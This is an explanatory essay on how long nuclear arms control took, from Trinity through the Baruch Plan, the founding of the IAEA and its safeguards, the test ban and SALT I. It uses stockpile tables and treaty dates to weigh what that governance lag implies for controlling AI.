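# The delay between the first nuclear weapons and effective arms control, and what it implies for AI

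## What counts as effective arms control, and how long it took

Nuclear arms control means agreed limits on the testing, spread, number or use of nuclear weapons, and agreed ways for governments to communicate about them. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Less than a month later, it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The United States’ Nuclear Inventory* (2020). It took eighteen years for the leading nuclear powers to accept a treaty restricting their tests, and nearly twenty-seven for the two largest of them to sign limits on their missiles.

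Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and agreed rules now govern a good part of nuclear activity. This record may be a reason to hope that humanity can also survive the arrival of artificial intelligence and bring it partly under control, but how strong a reason depends on how long nuclear arms control took and how much risk the world ran in the meantime. If the risk was small during the two decades governments spent working out what to do, the nuclear case is a fair precedent for learning as one goes. If it was large, the good outcome owes a lot to luck. In either case, the precedent helps only if AI, whose governing institutions mostly date from 2023 or later, allows a similar number of years.

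That stretch is a learning period, when a dangerous technology exists and governments are still working out how to control it, often in response to crises. Its length is the governance lag, measured from a stated starting event to an institution that passes a stated test of effectiveness. Both the event and the test need to be chosen carefully, because the nuclear lag can be one year or several decades depending on the choice.

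### Bombs, missiles and treaties

A fission bomb, the type that the United States used in 1945, releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and designers can make it far more powerful. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* puts the combined yield of the two warheads that the United States held at the end of 1945 at 0.04 megatons, where a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The thermonuclear device that the United States exploded at Bikini atoll in March 1954 yielded about 15 megatons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. That is as much as 750 of the 1945 warheads. Both superpowers had the technology by then,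 as the first American hydrogen device dates from November 1952 and the first Soviet one from August 1953.

The means of delivery changed as well. Until the end of the 1950s, bombers carried practically all American strategic warheads, those meant for targets in the Soviet Union itself. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists the first six warheads on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1959 and the first 34 on submarine-launched missiles in 1960, alongside roughly 7,000 on bombers. An ICBM reaches its target in about half an hour and cannot be recalled, whereas a bomber took hours and its commanders could call it back.

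Two states built nearly all nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that states had produced more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, 53 percent American and 44 percent Soviet or Russian. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Britain became a nuclear-weapon state in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, but for most of the period arms control consisted of what Washington and Moscow could agree on.

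A treaty takes effect in stages, which can be far apart. By signing, governments accept the text and agree not to defeat its purpose, but its obligations do not yet apply. A state formally consents to those obligations by ratifying the treaty; in the United States, the president does this after two-thirds of the Senate has approved. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it to meet the conditions it sets. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, took 66 days from signature to entry into force. Ministers signed it on 5 August, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, President Kennedy ratified it on 7 October, and it entered into force on 10 October.

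The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, took twenty months to go from signature to entry into force. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 59 other countries signed it on 1 July 1968. Soviet troops then invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Senate adjourned without voting on the treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The Senate gave its consent in March 1969. The Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* dates President Nixon's ratification to 24 November 1969, but the United States deposited its instrument of ratification only on 5 March 1970, the day the treaty entered into force.

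### Three tests of an effective institution

An institution counts as effective if it is in force, it binds someone to do what they otherwise would not do, and others can check compliance.

After a Soviet nuclear test on 3 November 1958, the three nuclear powers of the day stopped testing for nearly three years without a treaty. This was a moratorium, a halt that each party declares for itself and can end without breaking an agreement, and it rested on a handful of public statements with differing conditions. At the end of December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound. The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and did so on 1 September. The 1972 agreement on strategic missiles also let a government leave, but only slowly and in public. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim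 Agreement*, a party had to give six months' notice and state which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The Soviet Union and the West disagreed about the third test, that others can check compliance. In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower that no state could explode a bomb without other countries recording it, so a ban on testing needed no international control. Eisenhower answered that disarmament plans needed inspection "to be effective, and not simply a mirage". According to the U.S. Department of State, this disagreement was the central and most persistent barrier to a test ban. The third test only partly adopts the Western position, because checking need not involve inspectors. The 1963 treaty covers the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where both sides agreed that their existing detection systems were good enough. The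 1972 agreements rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismographs and other sensors. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Each party also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them.

These tests measure how firm a commitment is, which can differ from how much good it did. The moratorium fails on force and bindingness, yet it stopped American, Soviet and British nuclear explosions for about 34 months. The Moscow–Washington hotline passes the tests, although it removed no weapons from any arsenal.

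### The dates

The table below lists the main steps in chronological order and shows how long after Trinity and the first Soviet test each one came. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the time to signature and the second is the time to entry into force.

| Step | Signed or begun | In force | Years from Trinity | Years from first Soviet test | Binding when it began? | Checkable when it began? |
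|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | 1 Aug 1946 | 1 Jan 1947 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 3.1 / 2.7 before it | Yes, inside the United States | Yes, by Congress and the courts |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 26 Oct 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 11.3 / 12.0 | 7.2 / 7.9 | Barely | Mostly on paper |
| Test moratorium | 4 Nov 1958 | Never | 13.3 | 9.2 | No | In part |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 20 June 1963 | Same day | 17.9 | 13.8 | Yes, narrowly | Yes, by using it |
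| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 18.1 / 18.2 | 13.9 / 14.1 | Yes, except underground | Yes |
| NPT | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 23.0 / 24.6 | 18.8 / 20.5 | Yes, for states without the bomb | In part |
| SALT I: Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 26.9 / 27.2 | 22.7 / 23.1 | Yes | Yes |
| SALT I: Interim Agreement on offensive missiles | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 26.9 / 27.2 | 22.7 / 23.1 | In part | Yes |

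The last two columns are judgements, and several are debatable. The Atomic Energy Act put the American bomb programme under a civilian commission. The Act was enforced, but it bound only one country, and no foreign government could rely on it. The IAEA, which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, could at first check only what states chose to submit to inspection.

The hotline memorandum, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding*, required each government to set up the link on its own territory, keep it working, and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. These duties were new to both sides, and each could check whether the other's terminal worked by sending it a message. The memorandum took effect the day it was signed, but the line did not open until the end of August.

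Under the NPT, verification came later than the commitments. The treaty relies on safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the IAEA uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each state without nuclear weapons first had to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the agency, alone or in a group. The treaty did not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Several volunteered some of their civil facilities, but the American agreement entered into force only in December 1980 and the Soviet one in June 1985. Their main commitment in the treaty, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, is almost impossible to verify.

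The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a strict agreement on missile defence and a looser one on offensive missiles. Under the strict one, the ABM Treaty, neither country could build a nationwide system for shooting down incoming missiles, and each could defend only two areas, according to a U.S. Department of State analysis. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the looser one as a holding action that essentially froze launchers at the levels each side had reached while negotiators worked on something better. It had a five-year term and barred new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It still allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on submarines, against a baseline of 740 in operation or under construction, if it retired older launchers in exchange. Whether such a freeze changes what a state does depends on what the state was planning to build, hence the "in part".

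How long effective arms control took depends on what counts as arms control. The hotline agreement came after 17.9 years and is the first between the superpowers in the table to pass all three tests, though it only provided a means of communication. (The Antarctic Treaty, in force from 1961, had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed inspections, but no nuclear power had a weapons programme there to give up.) The first limit on something the nuclear powers were actually doing was the test ban, which entered into force after 18.2 years. Limits on the main strategic weapons took 27 years. If arms control means destroying warheads, it has still not been achieved, and Kristensen and Norris observed in 2013 that arms control agreements had traditionally not required this.

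By comparison, the choice between signature and entry into force matters little. It changes the date of the test ban by about two months and that of the NPT by twenty, the largest change. It hardly matters for SALT I, because both delegations agreed that from the day of signature neither side would do anything the agreements would prohibit.

### When to start the clock

Trinity is the obvious starting event, because there were no nuclear weapons to control before it. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, is also a reasonable choice. Until then only one country had the bomb, and a mutual limit on testing or missiles needs at least two parties with something to limit. Counting from the Soviet test, the test ban came after 13.9 years instead of 18.1, and SALT I after 22.7 instead of 26.9.

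Measuring the delay from 1949 leaves out the four years in which the problem was smallest. On 15 November 1945, four months after Trinity, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission to eliminate the use of atomic energy for destructive purposes. The effort failed, and that failure is arguably the most important event in the whole delay.

Other starting points shorten the wait further:

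- From the first hydrogen device, in November 1952, the test ban took a little under eleven years and SALT I about nineteen and a half.
- From the first ICBM warheads in the American stockpile, in 1959, SALT I took about thirteen years. This is perhaps the fairest measure of how fast diplomats dealt with missiles, since nobody in 1945 had an ICBM to limit.
- From the start of negotiations, the test ban took eight years (the first talks date from May 1955), and SALT I took two and a half.

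All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The shorter ones leave out the time before negotiations began, which for SALT I is most of the delay. A comparison with AI has to count both delays from the same kind of event, such as the first demonstration or the first rival. It would be misleading to count the nuclear delay from the first working device and the AI delay from the first serious alarm, or the reverse.

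Dates of this kind show the order of events and the time between them, but they are much weaker evidence of cause. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the test ban two months after that. The crisis may have contributed to both agreements, but the test ban negotiations had been going since 1955, and in 1962 Britain and the United States had offered the Soviet Union a ban that excluded underground tests, a year before Khrushchev accepted one. The dates would be the same whether the crisis changed minds in Moscow or a long negotiation reached its end. Only records of what the participants thought and said can show which happened.

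### What the superpowers built meanwhile

The superpowers kept building nuclear weapons while they negotiated. The American figures below are official. The first two come from the Department of Energy and the rest from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

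| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949, first Soviet test | 170 | 1 | 171 |
| 1955, test ban talks begin | 2,422 | 200 | 2,622 |
| 1963, hotline and test ban | 28,133 | 4,238 | 32,371 |
| 1972, SALT I | 26,516 | 14,478 | 40,994 |
| 1986, peak of the world total | 23,317 | 45,000 | 68,317 |

The Soviet column is less reliable than the American one because Moscow has published no series comparable to the declassified American counts. A figure as round as 45,000 is plainly an estimate. Even for the United States, outside estimates were too high before the government released its counts. For 1949, Vaynman and Williams (2005) give 200 American weapons and the CNDP table gives 235, while the declassified count is 170. For 1963 and 1972, the same table is only about 5 percent above the official numbers. The American totals also exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement,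 but none of these problems changes the broad picture.

Arms control mostly failed to limit the nuclear build-up. In the eight years between the first test ban talks and the treaty, the two arsenals together grew twelvefold. When the treaty entered into force, the American stockpile was already at 90 percent of its 1967 peak of 31,255 warheads. After that peak it shrank by some 15 percent before SALT I, with no treaty requiring it. SALT I set the first agreed ceiling on strategic missiles in 1972, but the Soviet stockpile roughly tripled over the next fourteen years, and the number of warheads in the world began to fall only at the end of that period. The Soviet growth was possible partly because the agreement limited launchers but not the warheads they carried. The United States had developed missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and the encyclopedia article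 *SALT Treaties* argues that the failure to restrict these missiles seriously undercut the value of the limits.

The number of warheads does not measure how dangerous an arsenal is. Before any treaty limited the American stockpile, its total explosive power fell from a peak of about 20,500 megatons in 1960 to about 8,500 in 1972, even as the number of warheads rose by two-fifths. Two forces with the same number of warheads may also carry quite different risks of accidental war, because commanders can recall bombers but not missiles. Neither treaty dates nor stockpile counts show how likely anyone was to use these weapons in a given year.

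## The first two years: civilian control at home and failure at the United Nations

American officials began working on domestic and international control within months of the Trinity test. By August 1946 they had a law that put the bomb programme under a civilian commission. By the end of that year, the attempt to put atomic energy worldwide under an international authority had effectively failed. Congress could settle the domestic question by itself, but international control needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which was still building its first bomb. Many of the same people worked on both efforts, so the different outcomes had little to do with how seriously they took the bomb.

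### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act

On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass a bill introduced by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it stalled in the Senate because some provisions seemed to let the military keep its influence indirectly. The bill put a powerful administrator and deputy in charge of the new commission and allowed exceptions to the rule that both should be civilians. Critics were simplifying when they called this military control, because the May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian control, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The dispute was about how large a role military officers could have.

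Many atomic scientists thought the bill left the military far too much control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites the historian Jessica Wang's finding that about thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 and gained influence out of proportion to their numbers. Other scientists supported the bill, including Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime science policy, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory at Los Alamos. In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies were operating in Canada and the United States. General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb programme, may have been the source. The reports strengthened the case for military control, and Truman, following public opinion, refused for a time to support the advocates of civilian control.

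Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, introduced in December 1945, provided for five full-time commissioners. Congress added a Military Liaison Committee, which gave the armed forces a formal voice. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 1 June 1946 and the House by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, according to Surf Wiki's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman signed it on 1 August.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission a near-total monopoly. The commission owned all fissile material in the country (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and every plant able to produce enough of it for a bomb. The president had to transfer all existing weapons to the commission, which could make new ones only with his consent, renewed at least once a year. The Act also created a category of "restricted data", covering the making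 and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

These secrecy rules ended wartime sharing with Britain, whose scientists had joined the American programme as junior partners. The commission could not exchange even industrial information with other nations, including allies, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to go on cooperating, but they kept the agreement so secret that Truman did not know of it, and he ignored it when he found out. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

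The Act nevertheless left room for an international agreement. Under section 8, any later treaty approved by the Senate would override any part of the Act that conflicted with it. Truman signed the Act seven weeks after his representative had proposed, at the United Nations, an international authority that could have partly replaced it.

### Who held the bombs

Section 6 of the Act let the president order the commission to deliver its weapons to the armed forces without a new law. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Officers still needed the president's authority, direct or delegated, to use the weapons, but that requirement did not come from the Act, which had no rules on use.

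Civilian control probably reduced the danger of war only slightly. While it lasted, military commanders did not hold the bombs, which gave some protection against unauthorised use. But control was strictest when the arsenal was smallest. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and custody had passed to the military before the stockpile reached the tens of thousands. The Act also did not limit how many weapons the commission built, since the president set production each year.

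The years of American monopoly are the best test of whether civilian custody kept the peace, because several generals and prominent intellectuals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the lack of an attack to a war-weary public, confidence in the American lead, the toll of a general war in Europe, and a shortage of bombs and of intelligence on targets, but do not list civilian custody as a reason.

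The commission did improve the government's knowledge of its own stockpile. Wartime secrecy had been so strict that in January 1946 military planners assumed they would need 196 bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, when the country had about seven at the end of that year. In 1947 David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, took an inventory, and Truman was visibly shocked at how few bombs there were.

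### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly created its own Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, a month after Stalin had agreed to the idea in Moscow. Its members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada. According to *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), a summary in the journal *International Organization*, the commission's reports and recommendations needed the Council's approval. The Soviet Union had a veto on the Council, so it could block any plan.

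To prepare an American proposal, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Its scientific and business consultants, led by Oppenheimer, finished their report in March 1946. They concluded that inspecting national atomic programmes would not be enough, and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every activity with military potential. States would keep safe activities such as power reactors. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would have a decisive lead if the system collapsed.

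The line between safe and dangerous activities depended partly on denaturing, or adding another isotope to nuclear fuel so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. The report conceded that a state with enough engineering skill could remove the added isotope. Other scientists, and Groves, soon criticised the plan for relying on denaturing, which did not work.

Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. His main change was to add enforcement. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Acheson and Lilienthal's group had deliberately left this out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no Security Council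 veto to block it. Five days after he presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different one.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Exchange of information, in stages | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | United States gives them up in the final stage | Same, with no early concessions | United States destroys them within three months |
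| Mines and plants | International authority owns mines and dangerous plants | Authority manages dangerous plants; private firms do the mining and refining | No international ownership |
| Punishment | No provision | Swift penalties, without a veto | Each state's own laws; veto remains |

Each side asked the other to take the first large risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits while the United States was still free to make bombs. Washington could then withdraw with that information, having given up almost nothing. The Soviet plan would have removed the American arsenal within months, before anyone could know whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

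Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less than he thought. His critics included Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace. They pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by war, whatever the UN's voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

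### The vote and the end of the commission

David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, analyses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the last three months of 1946. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November, Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet side on this point, and proposed calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. The Soviet side thus accepted inspection in principle, but kept it under a body where Moscow had a veto.

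On 30 December, ten members of the commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but a cable the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening shows it took place in the commission.) Gromyko objected that the report effectively revised the UN Charter on the veto, and that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should come first. The plan still could not get through the Security Council without Soviet consent.

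In March 1947 the UN Security Council asked for a second report, though few of those involved still expected agreement. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. In 1948 the United States, with the support of most of the commission, proposed suspending its work. The Ukrainian delegate told the Security Council that the proposal was an attempt to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions. The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 ended the nuclear monopoly that the United States had been offering to give up. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and the agency that followed in 1957 had much weaker powers.

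### Why serious people proposed it, and why it failed

The plans of 1946 would have been radical at any time. The UN Charter imposed nothing as intrusive, and nobody proposed anything comparable for any other weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about technologies such as AI, think the circumstances made such ideas respectable. People expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and the one they had just lived through seemed to prove that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already setting up new international bodies, and the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for control.

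But much of this support was weak. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic policy inside the State Department, and others wanted credit with the public, or someone to blame if the talks collapsed. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, even though 90 percent expected others to build one soon. By mid-1946 Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had, and both it and the Soviet government were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

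Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. Perhaps the most basic was the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where the Soviet plants were, which would have helped it bomb them. The Soviets had reason to fear this, given the calls for preventive war in the United States. It was also hard to design fair stages for an agreement when only one side had the weapon. Quarrels over Eastern Europe and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet espionage, made each government less willing to go first.

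American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. He would not discuss this effort, so few people could challenge his estimate. Bush and Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Trinity. If Truman had believed the shorter estimate, he would have seen the monopoly as something to trade while it still had value, although it could also have strengthened the case for a preventive attack.

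Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have been enough. They think success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or a much less hostile relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

### Was it a lost opportunity?

The argument that the United States wasted a chance rests mostly on the terms it offered. Wallace complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to disclose both before he decided whether to continue negotiating. Historians largely agree that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a weaker one. A more balanced offer was possible, and because nobody made one, nobody can show that Stalin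 would have rejected it.

Stalin's decisions are the main evidence on the other side. He ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so he cannot have been reacting to Baruch's terms. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory and seems not to have feared an arms race. The cables of late 1946 show that he followed the negotiations closely, but Holloway warns in his Wilson Center article that this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but this recollection by a loyal participant deserves less weight than Stalin's decision in 1945.

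Stalin would probably have refused any plan that required him to stop work on a bomb, including the Acheson–Lilienthal version. If there was an opportunity, it probably came earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations before the bomb existed. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. An approach then would at least have reached Stalin before Hiroshima, though he had spies inside the project and might have drawn the same conclusions from their reports as he later drew from the bombing.

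All the main plans of 1946 required governments to give up national atomic weapons. A smaller agreement might have been easier to accept. The hotline and the test ban of 1963 left both arsenals in place and needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. But in 1946 only the United States had any bombs, and it is hard to see what a similar agreement could have offered the Soviet Union.

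## Atoms for Peace and the slow start of the International Atomic Energy Agency

By December 1953 the Soviet Union had its own nuclear bombs, and the American government was ready to propose something much smaller than the plans of 1946. On 8 December President Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to create an agency that would spread the civil uses of nuclear energy and try to keep them from serving military ends. The IAEA was founded on 29 July 1957. Its inspectors made their first visit only in 1962, and its system for checking all the civil nuclear material in a country dates from the 1970s. Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. The agency took less than four years to found, but about twenty more to become the institution people now admire.

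### What each side wanted

Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal called for an international bank of nuclear material. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles, and the agency would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. He said governments could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, the issue over which the Baruch Plan had failed. If the bank drew enough from both superpowers, neither could launch a decisive nuclear attack on the other.

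The proposed bank of nuclear material never worked. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), calls the idea a technical fix, because diverting material could not shrink the American and Soviet arsenals unless both governments had decided to shrink them. The pledges support his view. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20.

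Eisenhower had other motives. According to the IAEA, he first planned to speak about nuclear fears, then chose to dwell on medicine, farming and electricity. Röhrlich thinks he wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks and to turn public attention away from weapons. Competition with Moscow was another motive. Senator John Pastore warned that "we shall have lost the battle" if the Soviet Union were first to bring atomic energy to Asia.

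The Soviet government at first dismissed the plan and demanded that everyone renounce nuclear weapons before discussing anything else. Its foreign minister, Molotov, also made a good technical objection, that civil programmes would spread weapons-grade material around the world. The American official Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the material from spreading, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

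In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead regardless, and early the next year it began drafting a statute with seven friendly governments. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955. Staying out would have left civil nuclear energy to American leadership, while membership offered political influence and scientific contacts. The Soviet Union also obtained a clause sending questions of international security to the Security Council, where it had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

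Twelve governments finished drafting the agency's statute in eight weeks in the spring of 1956. *The Cold War, the developing world*, a study based on archives in several countries, describes American–Soviet understanding in these years as at times strikingly good. Uranium producers and countries hoping for aid often opposed each other as blocs, and many of the countries hoping for aid feared "atomic colonialism". India's Homi Bhabha objected to a clause letting the agency demand custody of surplus plutonium, which he said would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries it helped. *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, reports that a larger conference approved the text on 23 October and that seventy states signed it three days later.

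### A cheap bargain

Under the Statute, the agency offered help with civil nuclear energy in return for inspection. A state that received a reactor or fuel through the agency had to promise not to use it for any military purpose and to give inspectors access at all times to the places, records and people concerned. A member that took no such help was legally required only to pay its share of the budget. The nuclear powers accepted no limit on their weapons.

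Governments did not need an emergency to reach such an agreement, because joining required little of them and they expected a great deal from it. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". About 1,500 delegates attended a UN conference on civil nuclear energy in Geneva in August 1955, where France even published its method for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Fear of the hydrogen bomb was in the background, but it was a constant fear rather than a response to a sudden crisis. The Suez and Hungary crises broke out within days of the signing, but governments still founded the agency, as the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) points out in a review of Röhrlich's book on it.

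The agency was weak because countries could get reactors without it. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, under which it applied its own safeguards. Many members of Congress preferred this arrangement because they could choose who received American material. The Soviet Union had 26 cooperation agreements by 1968 and required no inspections, only a promise of peaceful use and the return of used fuel.

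The IAEA suffered a bigger loss in Western Europe. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom, the nuclear organisation of the six countries of the European Communities, and to let it inspect itself. Robert McKinney, the American representative on the IAEA's board, warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about tying West Germany into a united Western Europe. The decision kept the agency's inspectors out of most of the region for almost two decades. It also removed the main Soviet reason for supporting inspection, because West Germany's nuclear industry was the one Moscow most wanted watched. Soviet delegates sided with India and other critics of safeguards.

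### The first safeguards: small reactors, then individual plants

In June 1958 the IAEA's board voted 17 to 6 to reject an Indian proposal to put off creating a safeguards division. The next month a Canadian physicist became the division's first member. Its first case came in January 1959, when Canada supplied uranium for a Japanese research reactor and the two governments asked the agency to safeguard it, partly to break the deadlock on the board.

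General rules for inspections followed on 31 January 1961. They covered reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors, but not large power stations or the plants that make and reprocess fuel. Inspectors could check the fuel and records at a reactor covered by an agreement. A state was entitled to a week's notice of each visit, including the inspectors' names. It could refuse any inspector and choose the route the others took into and out of the country. The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a research reactor in Norway that produced almost no power.

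In June 1963 the Soviet delegate surprised the board by supporting stronger safeguards. In February 1964 the board extended the rules to reactors of any size. It replaced them in 1965 with a simpler system, which it extended to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. The United States and Britain then began insisting that the IAEA take over from their own inspectors. Most of America's partners objected strongly, but they needed American fuel. By mid-1970 the board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors, ten power reactors and four other plants.

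These agreements generally applied to a particular plant or supply of material, though Mexico's covered its whole nuclear programme. Under the narrower agreements, inspectors could follow fuel from a safeguarded reactor into a reprocessing plant, but had no authority over a second reactor that the country had built for itself.

Why the Soviet Union changed its mind bears on whether crises produce institutions. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French negotiator, credited the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Fischer adds the Soviet quarrel with China, whose bomb programme Moscow had helped, but considers West Germany's growing nuclear programme the underlying cause. Moscow was already worried about West Germany in 1958, when it opposed safeguards, so that worry alone cannot explain the timing. The missile crisis or the break with China fits the date better, though this is an inference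 from chronology.

### Comprehensive safeguards

The NPT, in force from March 1970, obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Forty-eight governments negotiated a standard agreement, which the board approved in the spring of 1971.

The method resembles an audit. Each country divides its plants into areas and records the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. Operators periodically take inventory, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is never exactly zero because nobody can measure liquids and powders perfectly. In a 1967 trial at a reprocessing plant in New York State, it came to less than 0.3 percent of the material processed. That error was harmless for the low-enriched uranium in the trial, but the same percentage of several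 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for a bomb.

Inspectors could now account for material throughout a country's civil nuclear industry, but on routine visits they saw only agreed points at sites the government had declared. The agreement let the agency request special inspections elsewhere if it had grounds. A state could also withdraw material from safeguards for use as submarine fuel, since the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear propulsion.

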